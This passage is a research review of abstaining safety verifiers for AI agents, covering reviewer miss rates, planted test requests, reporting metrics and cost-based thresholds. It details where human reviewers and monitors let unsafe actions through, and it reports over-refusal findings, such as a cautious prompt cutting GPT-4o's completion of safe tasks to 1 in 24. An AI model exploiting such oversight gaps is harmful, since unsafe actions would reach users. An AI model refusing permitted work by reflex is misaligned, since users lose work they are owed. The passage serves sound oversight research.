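In medicine, a deferral message changed which errors people made. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute breathing failure, described in written cases. An AI estimated separately whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For one group, it withheld its wrong estimates and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's estimate was wrong or withheld.

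| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's wrong estimate | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the AI deferred, clinicians avoided the extra unneeded treatments that its wrong estimates caused, but they still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may also have contributed. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, and by 2 points among those who had.

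Bondi and colleagues' participants made one judgment per image, while the clinicians saw the AI's estimates for some conditions and a deferral for others. A verifier that abstains on a whole action is closer to the first experiment. One that confirms three conditions and abstains on the fourth is closer to the second, and its reviewers might take the three confirmations as reassurance about the fourth. If a message raised the reviewers' miss rate from 31% to 42%, as it did for the clinicians, B's false accepts would rise from 14 to 19.

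### When handing over improves the result

Handing cases over improves overall accuracy only if reviewers make fewer errors on those cases than the verifier would. The clinicians met this condition, since they did better after a deferral than after seeing a wrong estimate. However, the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which estimates the AI should withhold. A real system wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would show some wrong estimates.

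Bondi and colleagues calculated that passing 1% of wildlife images to people would make the combined system more accurate than either the model (97.2%) or the volunteers (96.1%) alone. It would also cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to 3. That calculation used the volunteers' old labels. If we weight the experiment's results by how often the model was right on deferred images, participants would get about 60% of those images right, against the model's 58%. On 1% of images, that gain would add only about 0.02 percentage points to overall accuracy, so nearly all of the benefit would be the saved labour.

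*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested how agents that operate a computer screen handle manipulative web pages, also found that human supervision helped. Supervised agents avoided more of the manipulative designs, mostly because people stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. Stopping prevents harm but leaves tasks unfinished, as a verifier's abstentions do. The supervisors also noticed fewer of the manipulative designs, because watching the agent narrowed their attention.

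### Planting known errors

Planting requests known to be unsafe reveals reviewers' miss rate, which ordinary records can't show because nobody knows which of the approved actions were unsafe. A planted request must not be able to run if someone approves it, and in Anthropic's study only the text on the screen was dangerous. Measuring a miss rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 planted requests, or 12,500 reviews if 1 request in 50 is planted.

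Reviewers' confidence is not a reliable measure of their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily identified defects that made a check fail, but often missed silent ones while remaining highly confident.

Planted errors can also improve detection. Airports in many countries insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea with students searching for rare letters. In one experiment with 32 students, planted targets raised detection of real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms.

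The benefit was limited to targets like the planted ones. In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O, and when all the planted targets were the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking may explain this, as it showed that planted targets drew people's gaze towards similar shapes but didn't make them inspect more of the picture. Reviewers who meet only planted file deletions may therefore get no better at noticing data leaks. The measured miss rate also depends on which errors are planted, and it will be too low if they are more obvious than the real ones.

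Other evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tried earlier, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they increased false alarms. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases led to no more detections than having two people read each scan. A second reviewer would cut a 20% miss rate to 4% if the two erred independently, but the reduction will be smaller if they find the same cases hard.

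### Showing the evidence and limiting the load

Hossain and colleagues' four interfaces show how much information can help.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

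Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Reviewers also took about twice as long per case with the better information as with the short description.

The statement described what the action would do and left reviewers to judge whether the user had allowed it. This seems a sensible way to present a verifier's reason for abstaining, given the harm that the AI's guesses did in Bondi and colleagues' experiment. But it works only if the verifier has found the relevant facts. The monitor that would write these statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test, so some prompts would not mention the danger.

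Requiring people to judge a case themselves first may not help. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports that physicians who had to make their own assessment were no better at overseeing a diagnostic AI.

The main evidence for limiting the number of requests is the decline during Anthropic's sessions and Turan's simulation. Turan's simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review until reliability reaches 20%. When the guard escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% at the best setting, which escalated 64% of actions. As Turan acknowledges, the best setting is below full escalation because the simulation assumes that reviewers tire. The simulation therefore can't show where the limit lies for real people.

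Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make people judge them well. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. Of their 140 rules, 114 told the assistant to ask, and when it asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions. However, the sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for fewer prompts to make much difference.

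## How should abstention be reported?

Verifier B decided 100 of 1,000 actions and got all 100 right. It is 100% accurate if we leave out its abstentions and 10% accurate if we count them as failures. A reader who sees only one figure could easily misjudge B.

### One mistake, three headline figures

Suppose B had accepted one of the 50 unsafe actions instead of abstaining on it. That mistake would be 0.1% of all presented cases, 1% of accepted cases and 2% of unsafe cases. An operator can use the share of all cases to estimate how many false accepts to expect per thousand requests (ARc's soundness measure is one minus this figure). A user can use the share of accepted cases to judge how far to trust an approval, and a security team can use the share of unsafe cases to see what fraction of unsafe actions get through. A verifier can lower the figures for all cases and for unsafe cases by abstaining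 at random, but it can lower the figure for accepted cases only by abstaining at a higher rate on cases it would wrongly accept than on cases it would rightly accept.

Accuracy has the same problem. Chudasama and colleagues report their neural network's accuracy as 53.7% with its two abstentions excluded and 51.2% with them counted as errors. The figures are close only because the network rarely abstained.

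It is harder to notice when developers remove undecided cases before they calculate anything. Without its 900 abstentions, B's test would consist of 100 actions, five of them unsafe, and B would have decided them all correctly. The share of unsafe actions would be the same as in the original test, so readers could detect the removal only from the test's smaller size.

Reports should include time-outs and crashes in their totals, because each one leaves an unchecked action for someone to deal with. If An and colleagues had dropped the 696 cases that LINC failed to translate, LINC's acceptance rate would have risen from 4.5% to 7.7% without it accepting any more answers.

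### How other fields count undecided cases

Under STARD 2015, a checklist for studies of medical diagnostic tests, researchers should state how they handled indeterminate results and missing data, both for the test under study and for the reference standard that supplies the truth. They should also tabulate the test's results against the reference standard and draw a diagram showing where participants dropped out. The rule about the reference standard matters for AI too, because the truth can be in doubt there. In the memory study, for example, nobody had verified that the "clean" machines were clean.

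STARD lets researchers choose how to handle inconclusive results. One strict method, intention to diagnose, counts each one as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. If we treat an unsafe action as the equivalent of disease, verifier B detects 100% of unsafe actions and clears 100% of safe ones when we exclude its abstentions. Both figures fall to 10% under intention to diagnose.

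Biometric systems such as fingerprint readers sometimes fail to capture a usable image. The testing standard ISO/IEC 19795-1 has a separate failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) for this. For a single attempt,

$$\text{FAR} = \text{FMR}\,(1-\text{FTA}), \qquad \text{FRR} = \text{FTA} + \text{FNMR}\,(1-\text{FTA}).$$

The false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) cover only the comparisons the system completed, while the false accept rate (FAR) and false reject rate (FRR) cover every attempt. A failed capture keeps out impostors and genuine users alike, so it lowers the FAR and raises the FRR. If we treat B's abstentions as failed captures, B has an FAR of 0% and an FRR of 90%. These rates don't cover what happens after a failed capture. If a guard waves through people whose fingerprints the reader couldn't capture, some of them may be impostors, just as reviewers may approve unsafe actions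 that a verifier defers.

Certified accuracy is a stricter measure that counts every abstention as a failure. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) introduced it for randomized smoothing, a method for making image classifiers robust. The classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image and abstains if the vote is too close. Its certified accuracy is the share of all test images that it gets right and for which it can guarantee, with high probability, that no change below a given size would alter the answer. Counting abstentions as failures prevents a classifier from looking good by abstaining, but it hides the difference between abstaining and being wrong. A verifier that decided all 1,000 actions and got 900 wrong would score 10%, the same as B.

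SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers, does distinguish the two. A tool earns 2 points for correctly reporting that a program meets its specification ("true") and 1 point for correctly reporting a violation ("false"). It loses 32 points for a wrong "true" and 16 for a wrong "false". An "unknown" scores zero, as does a crash or running out of time or memory. If a tool is right with probability *p*, answering "true" improves its expected score only when

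$$2p - 32(1-p) > 0,$$

or when *p* is above 94%. The threshold for "false" is the same.

The table applies these conventions to the two invented verifiers. Verifier A decided all 1,000 actions, with 10 false accepts and 60 false rejects.

| Convention | How an undecided case counts | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | Not at all | 7% | 0% |
| Intention to diagnose | As an error | Detects 80% of unsafe actions, clears 93.7% of safe ones | 10% and 10% |
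| Biometric rates | As not accepted | FAR 20%, FRR 6.3% | FAR 0%, FRR 90% |
| Certified accuracy | As a failure | 93% | 10% |
| SV-COMP score | As zero points | 540 | 195 |

B does better than A on selective risk and on the false accept rate, and worse on everything else.

### Putting a price on errors and abstentions

A's lead on the SV-COMP score depends on the competition's prices. If a wrong "true" cost 67 points instead of 32, B would win.

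Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give each question its own price. Their benchmark has 15,000 questions, half of them answerable and half calling for a refusal, for example because information is missing. A correct answer or an appropriate refusal earns 1 point. A wrong answer to question *i* costs $L_i$, and an unnecessary refusal costs $C_R$, which they set at 2. If the question is answerable and the model's answer is right with probability *p*, the model should answer when

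$$p \ge \frac{L_i - C_R}{1 + L_i}.$$

If the penalty for an error is 20, the model needs a confidence of at least 86%. That threshold would rise to 95% if unnecessary refusals carried no penalty, and fall to 48% if their penalty were 10.

Including abstentions in the score can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But it refused only 62% of the questions that called for a refusal, compared with 92% for Gemini. On the benchmark's overall measure, which runs from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.82 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.73.

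The weakness is that someone has to choose how much weight each error gets. Lei and colleagues got their weights by having language models compare questions in groups of four and pick those where a failure would do the most and the least harm. They checked some of these judgments against people's. This gives a plausible order of severity, but it doesn't establish how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one overdose.

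The score also depends on the mix of questions. A model that refused everything would average −0.5 points per question on this benchmark, because half of its refusals would be appropriate. If only 1 question in 50 called for a refusal, the same model would average −1.94. Developers who use such a score should therefore report it for several penalty values and a realistic mix of cases.

### Summarizing the risk–coverage curve

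Most of these figures describe a verifier at one threshold, and a developer can change them by moving it. To compare methods, researchers often summarize the whole risk–coverage curve by the area under it, called AURC, where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula for a finite test. Rank the *N* cases from most to least confident, and let $R_{(i)}$ be the error rate among the top *i*. Then

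$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}.$$

An error near the top of the ranking raises almost every term in this sum. With 1,000 cases, an error in first place adds about 7.5 to the sum, one in the middle about 0.7, and one in last place 0.001. A verifier that gets 70 cases wrong, as A did, but ranks all 70 at the bottom has an AURC of 0.0025. Moving one of those errors to the top would nearly quadruple the AURC, to 0.0100.

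Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this weight is excessive. They divide the errors at each threshold by all cases rather than by the decided ones, and call the result generalized risk. The area under its curve, AUGRC, is the share of all cases that the system decides wrongly, averaged over every coverage. For a classifier with accuracy *a*,

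$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

where the AUROC is that of the confidence score. Moving one error to the top in the example above raises AUGRC by only 37%.

Generalized risk at a single threshold has the same flaw as ARc's soundness, because a verifier can reduce it by abstaining. Averaging the risk over every coverage level removes that advantage, because the result doesn't depend on which threshold the verifier uses.

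The choice of area metric often affects which method looks best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, one method had a better AURC than another despite lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking, because the other had made a few very confident errors. The images misclassified with such high confidence were ambiguous or mislabelled.

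AURC's heavy weighting of confident errors still has some merit for a safety verifier. If false accepts are banned, a single very confident error greatly reduces coverage but would barely change AUGRC. It therefore seems sensible to check the labels of the most confident errors by hand and then report both AURC and AUGRC.

A report that gives an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) should also state how it was calculated. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which reproduces an earlier study, found that the original didn't state the coverage range for its AURC. The original reported the same area, 0.311, for two signals, which would make sense if the calculation stopped at 73.7% coverage. But it also reported 0.068 for a perfect ranking, and the shorter range would give about 0.01. The reproduction calculated the area over both the full range and the shorter one.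 It also warns against comparing AURC between datasets, because a dataset's base error rate limits its AURC.

The AURC can also depend on how results are combined. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) tested its classifier on five separate portions of the data. It notes that pooling the predictions can give a quite different AURC from averaging the five individual AURCs, because confidence was adjusted separately for each portion.

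One attempted remedy subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would have. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports this excess area, called E-AURC. The subtraction should isolate ranking quality, but Traub and colleagues cite several studies in which E-AURC still depended on accuracy.

The area under the curve does not show how the verifier performs at the threshold its operators will use. It may also include coverages that nobody would consider, though Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the range in such cases. And it treats all decided cases as equally useful. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) give the example of a system that assesses lung cancer risk from scans. The system could do well by deciding only the scans with clear outcomes, where radiologists need the least help.

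Coverage at a fixed risk is closer to what an operator needs. It is the share of cases a system decides when its threshold is set to meet a chosen error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm to set the threshold and reports coverage for a range of target error rates.

A single target can mislead. Going by the observed error rates, the system that read chemical drawings would have 82% coverage with a target of 12%, 52% with a target of 2%, and none at all with a target of 1%. The verifier may also miss its target on new data. *Entropy Alone* measures this as the average of

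$$|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha) - \alpha|$$

over a range of targets α, where $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$ is the error rate on the test data. The absolute value treats a system that is two points safer than its target the same as one that is two points more dangerous. For a safety verifier, the direction of the miss should be reported too.

### When abstaining is sometimes the right answer

The risk–coverage curve counts every abstention as lost coverage, even if no verdict could have been justified. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates justified abstentions from unnecessary ones. Its agents investigate hospital records to answer questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The possible verdicts are "yes", "no" and two kinds of "indeterminate", one for missing data and one for medically ambiguous evidence. The over-commitment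 rate is the share of indeterminate cases on which the agent answers yes or no. The over-abstention rate is the share of decidable cases on which it abstains.

One patient with liver disease was confused and had fluid in the abdomen. An infection of the fluid could have caused the confusion, but the record contained no test for one, so the right verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen of 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, with a stated confidence of 78% to 100%.

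Across 750 cases, over-commitment rates ranged from 21.3% to 55.3% and over-abstention rates from 7.3% to 16.5%. Over-commitment was the higher rate for all 16 systems, and Chatrath and colleagues conclude that they all abstain too little. However, the published percentages imply that over-commitment was measured on 150 indeterminate cases and over-abstention on 600 decidable ones, so Claude Opus 5's rates of 32.0% and 10.5% correspond to 48 over-commitments and 63 over-abstentions. By the same calculation, seven systems made more over-abstentions than over-commitments. The main problem with those seven seems to be that they abstain on the wrong cases rather than too rarely.

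The benchmark's measures also handle failed runs inconsistently. Accuracy counts a missing or unreadable verdict as an error. The two abstention measures include it in the denominator but never in the numerator, so a system that crashed on every case would have over-commitment and over-abstention rates of zero. Some other measures exclude runs without a readable report.

Both rates also require someone to decide which cases are indeterminate. Here the reference verdicts came mostly from a majority vote of three AI systems, two of which were also among the systems tested. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 70 verdicts and agreed with 64. They agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts, but with only 18 of the 24 on which one system had dissented.

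### Safety, usability and informed refusal

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes three measures for agents that should pause when they lack information or approval. In one test scenario, the agent receives a request for a $500 bonus for "Sarah" at a company with two employees of that name.

- The safety rate is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stops or issues a warning.
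- The usability rate is the share of safe scenarios that it completes without unnecessary friction.
- The informed-refusal rate is the share of stops that name the missing condition.

They argue for reporting all three together, because an agent that refuses everything has a perfect safety rate. B would have a safety rate of 100% and a usability rate of 10%.

Seven models were tested with no special instructions, with a prompt asking for caution, and with a separate program that checked each action. The table shows three of the models.

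| Model | Setup | Safety rate | Usability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No instructions on caution | 53.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | Cautious prompt | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | Checking program | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No instructions on caution | 61.7% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cautious prompt | 75.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Checking program | 90.0% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No instructions on caution | 80.0% | 45.8% |
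| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cautious prompt | 81.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Checking program | 90.8% | 91.7% |

The cautious prompt made GPT-4o look much safer, but with it the model completed only one of 24 safe scenarios. A single configuration, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the checking program, had both the highest safety rate and the highest usability rate in the study, though it tied with other setups on each.

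The usability rate of 91.7% is 22 of 24 scenarios, which gives a 95% interval from 73% to 99%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the 24 scenarios appear to be paraphrases of only four originals. The setup with the checking program also had an extra instruction in its prompt not to ask again once the user had approved, which may account for some of the gain in usability.

The safety rate also differs slightly from one minus the false-accept rate. Some warnings that count as stops come after the action has run, when the program can't confirm that it worked. On the other hand, according to the paper, the agent declined without calling a tool in some of the unsuccessful scenarios.

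The informed-refusal rate was 100% with the checking program because the program can't block an action without naming a condition, so the rate doesn't show that the condition was the right one. For the other setups, a language model judged whether each refusal was informative.

### Results with the abstention gates removed

"Abstention rate is a result, not a safety feature", write Chudasama and colleagues. They propose seven items for studies whose labels nobody has verified:

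1. For each case, a record of how reliable its label is.
2. How often simple rules contradict the labels, and how the indicators behind those rules differ between infected and clean machines.
3. How often the model ranks an infected snapshot above its clean counterpart, including near-ties.
4. A comparison with simpler models.
5. A comparison with shuffled labels, and the smallest effect that the test could detect.
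6. How well the stated probabilities match the results.
7. The share of cases sent to review, the coverage, the results with the abstention gates removed, and the precision at a realistic rate of infection.

Results without gates are useful for any verifier that abstains, because they show whether the abstentions come from a cautious policy or from a score that carries no information. Chudasama and colleagues removed all the memory monitor's gates together, so their test doesn't show what each one did. The monitor's log does show that a gate measuring variation between repeated runs fired in 41 of the 42 abstentions, so removing only the other gates would have changed at most one of them.

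Precision can be much lower at a realistic rate of infection. On a test set where most machines were infected, 69% of the snapshots that the neural network flagged as malicious were malicious. If 1 machine in 100 were infected, that share would fall to 1.4%.

Good calibration and coverage figures don't guarantee that a verifier is sound. On the large public collection with the misleading shortcut, everything in items 6 and 7 looked excellent, and the problem showed only in items 1, 2 and 4.

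### A reporting table for Verifier B

The table below combines these proposals. B, its reasons for abstaining and its reviewers' error rates are all invented. The reviewers approve 20% of unsafe actions and refuse 7% of safe ones. In the rows on the curve and on forced verdicts, A is assumed to be the same model as B with a lower threshold.

| Item | Verifier B | Where the item comes from |
|---|---|---|
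| Counts by verdict and truth | Accepted: 95 safe, 0 unsafe. Rejected: 0 safe, 5 unsafe. Abstained: 855 safe, 45 unsafe | STARD |
| Reasons for abstention | 600 ambiguous, 250 unfamiliar, 50 time-outs | STARD, Chatrath and colleagues, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian |
| 95% upper bounds | False-accept rate 5.8% (0 of 50); unsafe share of accepts 3.1% (0 of 95) | STARD asks for intervals; giving both denominators is an inference |
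| Risk–coverage curve | 0% risk at 10% coverage, 7% at 100% | Fisch and colleagues, Traub and colleagues |
| Forced verdicts on undecided cases | 70 of 900 wrong (7.8%) | Adapted from Chudasama and colleagues |
| Outcomes after review | 9 of 45 unsafe actions approved, 60 of 855 safe actions refused, 75 hours of work | Inference from the evidence on reviewers |
| Conditions of the test | 1,000 actions, 5% unsafe; threshold and prompt fixed beforehand; no attackers; truth established independently of the verifier | Partly STARD; fixing the prompt and stating whether attackers took part are inferences |

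If there is room for only one row, it should give the counts, because a reader can calculate every ratio and both bounds from them. The conditions should include the exact prompt, because its wording can change the error rates considerably, as it did for the citation checkers.

The row on forced verdicts shows that 830 of the 900 verdicts B withheld would have been right. After review, B's system allows 890 safe actions, as many as A allows without reviewers, and only one fewer unsafe action than A. Outcomes after review are the hardest item to obtain. Developers who estimate them from planted requests should report how many they planted.

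## How much abstention should be allowed, and how can a limit be kept?

Imagine an operator who pays $5 for each human review and loses $50,000 whenever an unsafe action runs. If an action has a probability *p* of being unsafe, accepting it costs *p* × $50,000 on average, while deferring it costs $5. Accepting is the better choice only if

$$p \le \frac{\text{cost of a deferral}}{\text{cost of a false accept}} = \frac{5}{50{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

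This is Chow's rule, applied to a verifier that either accepts or abstains. The same reasoning gives a limit for rejection. If blocking a safe action costs $50, rejecting is cheaper than a review once *p* exceeds 90%, and the verifier should abstain when *p* is between the two limits. If blocking a safe action costs less than $5, the verifier should never abstain.

The rule as stated assumes perfect reviewers. If they approve a share *m* of the unsafe actions they see, a review prevents less harm, and the limit rises to

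$$p \le \frac{\text{cost of a deferral}}{(1-m) \times \text{cost of a false accept}}.$$

With a miss rate of 20%, that is 1 in 8,000, and with the 86.4% miss rate of Anthropic's testers, about 1 in 1,360. A verifier should therefore accept more without review when its reviewers have a higher miss rate.

A high abstention rate can be the right choice under this rule. If verifiers A and B are one model at two thresholds, moving from B's threshold to A's adds 805 accepts, 10 of them false (about 1 in 80). At $50,000 per false accept, the operator should pay to have these cases reviewed, unless a better score can separate the false accepts from the rest. If a false accept cost less than about $400, accepting all 805 would be cheaper.

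The rule can also be used to work out how large a loss an operator's limit implies. An operator who pays $5 to review every action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe is treating a false accept as a $5 million loss. Demanding zero false accepts implies an infinite loss, because only then does the limit on that chance reach zero.

### Harms that are hard to price

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that the cost of abstaining is hard to set when it has different units from the cost of an error. For example, an abstention may take staff hours while an error causes injuries. Average costs can also mislead when a loss would be ruinous. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50 million has the same average cost as a certain loss of $50,000, but a company worth $20 million could survive only the second. The operator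 also pays for the reviews while other people may suffer most of the harm, so the operator is likely to set the cost of a false accept too low.

These are good reasons to distrust a single dollar figure, but they don't justify demanding zero false accepts. If a false accept were infinitely bad, the operator would have to reject every action, because reviewers approve some of the unsafe actions deferred to them. Outright rejection makes sense for a few actions, such as destroying the only backup of a database, and the simplest way to enforce it is to deny the agent access to the backup. For everything else, any threshold implies a dollar figure for a false accept, even if nobody has written it down.

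It makes sense to set separate limits for different levels of severity. The costs in this table are invented, and each review costs $5.

| Kind of action | Cost of a false accept | Highest acceptable probability of being unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file that has a saved earlier version | $50 | 1 in 10 |
| Changing a live service | $50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deleting customer data | $5 million | 1 in 1 million |

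A single threshold for all three would either send harmless edits to people for review or let dangerous deletions through. The stricter limits are also hard to verify. By the rule of three, showing that at most 1 accept in 10,000 is unsafe takes about 30,000 checked accepts without an error, and the limit in the last row would take 3 million. No realistic test could support that limit, so an operator might as well send every such deletion to a person.

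### A price, a cap on risk or a floor on coverage

Franc and colleagues compare three ways to say how much abstention is acceptable. The first assigns a loss to each abstention and minimizes the total expected loss, as Chow did. The second caps the selective risk and maximizes coverage. The third sets a floor on coverage and minimizes the selective risk. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which is to abstain when the conditional risk, the expected loss from deciding a particular case, is above a threshold. For a verifier that either accepts or abstains, the conditional risk is the loss from a false accept times the probability that the case is unsafe.

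If a verifier accepts one action and abstains on a less risky one, swapping the two decisions leaves coverage unchanged and reduces the expected number of false accepts. The best policy under any of the three formulations therefore accepts the least risky actions first, and the formulations differ only in where it stops accepting.

For example, a verifier might check 1,000 actions, of which 600 each have a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, 200 a 1% chance, 150 a 5% chance and 50 a 30% chance.

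| Formulation | Setting | Actions accepted | Unsafe share of accepts | Riskiest action accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price on abstention | A deferral costs 2% as much as a false accept | 800 | 0.3% | 1% |
| Cap on risk | At most 1% of accepts are unsafe | 935 | 1.0% | 5% |
| Floor on coverage | At least 90% of actions accepted | 900 | 0.8% | 5% |

In the second row, the verifier has room for only 135 of the 150 actions with a 5% risk, and it picks those 135 at random. Franc and colleagues include such a random choice in their general rule. The random choice is unnecessary when risks vary continuously, because hardly any cases then lie exactly on the threshold.

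The formulation that puts a penalty on abstaining needs an accurate probability that each action is unsafe. For the other two, the verifier only has to rank the actions correctly, because labelled data can then be used to set the threshold, as selection with guaranteed risk does for a cap on risk.

The table shows that a cap on average risk lets the verifier accept actions with five times the permitted risk, as long as safer ones balance them out. If the agents also performed 1,000 harmless steps, and these counted as accepts, the same 1% cap would let the verifier accept all 150 actions with a 5% risk and 32 of the 50 with a 30% risk. The cap should therefore exclude routine steps that nobody doubts, or apply separately to each level of severity.

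### When a limit forces a verdict

A limit on the abstention rate sets a minimum coverage, but doesn't by itself limit risk. Suppose an update gives the agents a new tool, which raises the risk of 200 of the safest actions in the example to 30%. To keep coverage at 90%, the verifier now has to accept 150 of the 250 riskiest actions. The expected number of false accepts rises from about 8 to 55, although the abstention rate hasn't changed. If rejections also count towards coverage, the verifier could reject those 150 actions instead, but about 105 of them would be safe.

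Lenders and colleagues designed a classifier that abstains on confident predictions that appear to discriminate against a group. If its coverage floor doesn't let it abstain on all of them, it reverses some instead, without the human review that the designers had intended for these cases.

Adding a cap on risk prevents this, but the cap may conflict with the limit on abstention. After the update, a verifier that keeps the unsafe share of accepts at 1% can accept only 690 of the 1,000 actions, so it can't also reach 90% coverage. It is safer to keep the cap on risk and report that the limit on abstention can't be met. The operator can then hire reviewers, slow the agents down or withdraw the new tool.

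### Certifying risk and coverage together

Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, give a procedure that works this way. It tests a list of candidate settings on labelled data and bounds three quantities at once:

$$R = \frac{E[AL]}{E[A]}, \qquad p_{\text{acc}} = E[A], \qquad U = E[Av - c(1-A)].$$

*A* is 1 if the system decides a case and 0 if it abstains, *L* is the loss from a wrong decision, *v* is the value of deciding the case, and *c* is the cost of abstaining. *R* is the selective risk, $p_{\text{acc}}$ is the coverage, and *U* is the average net benefit per case. With high probability, the chosen setting has a selective risk below the cap, a coverage above the floor, and a net benefit above a stated figure. If no setting passes the risk and coverage tests, the procedure returns "infeasible".

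Requiring a positive net benefit can rule out a system that meets a weak coverage floor. If each decision is worth $1 and each abstention costs $5, a system breaks even at about 83% coverage. At 90% coverage it gains an average of 40 cents per case, and at 80% it loses 20 cents.

The guarantee takes a lot of data. By their formula, with 35 candidate settings and 95% confidence, certifying a selective risk of at most 1% takes roughly 2,700 error-free decisions, nine times as many as for a single threshold fixed in advance. A system that decides half of its cases therefore needs about 5,300 labelled cases, and one that decides only a tenth needs about 27,000.

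Like other such guarantees, this one no longer holds if the cases change or if developers adjust the settings or limits after looking at the certification data. The procedure could certify coverage 22 percentage points higher than an older method on one image dataset, but the older method did better on another.

### The least review that meets a target

Instead of choosing an abstention rate, an operator can choose how reliable the whole system has to be and find the smallest amount of review that achieves it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose this approach. The team, mostly at the company Scale AI, applied it to 16 AI systems and the 750 clinical audits of CliniCARE-Bench. Each system stated its confidence in each verdict, and audits below a confidence threshold went to a human reviewer. The reliability of the combined system is

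$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h,$$

where *c* is the share of audits accepted without review, *a* is the system's accuracy on those audits, and $a_h$ is the reviewers' success rate on the rest.

Each threshold was chosen on half of the audits to give a reliability 5 percentage points above the target, then tested on the other half. A system qualified for the 76% target if the 95% lower bound on its reliability was at least 76%.

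| System | Accuracy without review | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Lowest reviewer success rate that still qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more of its audits reviewed. Its stated confidence was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.601 against Sonnet 5's 0.681. Both models' stated confidence was still useful. If each model's accuracy was the same in both halves of the data, matching its reliability by choosing audits at random would have meant sending reviewers about 75% of Sonnet 5's audits and 58% of GPT-5.4's.

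GLM-5.2 was more accurate than either and needed the least review, but it did not qualify because its estimate was barely above the target. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that it would have needed 32% review to qualify. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence levels, and in the first half of the data it met the target only when everything was reviewed.

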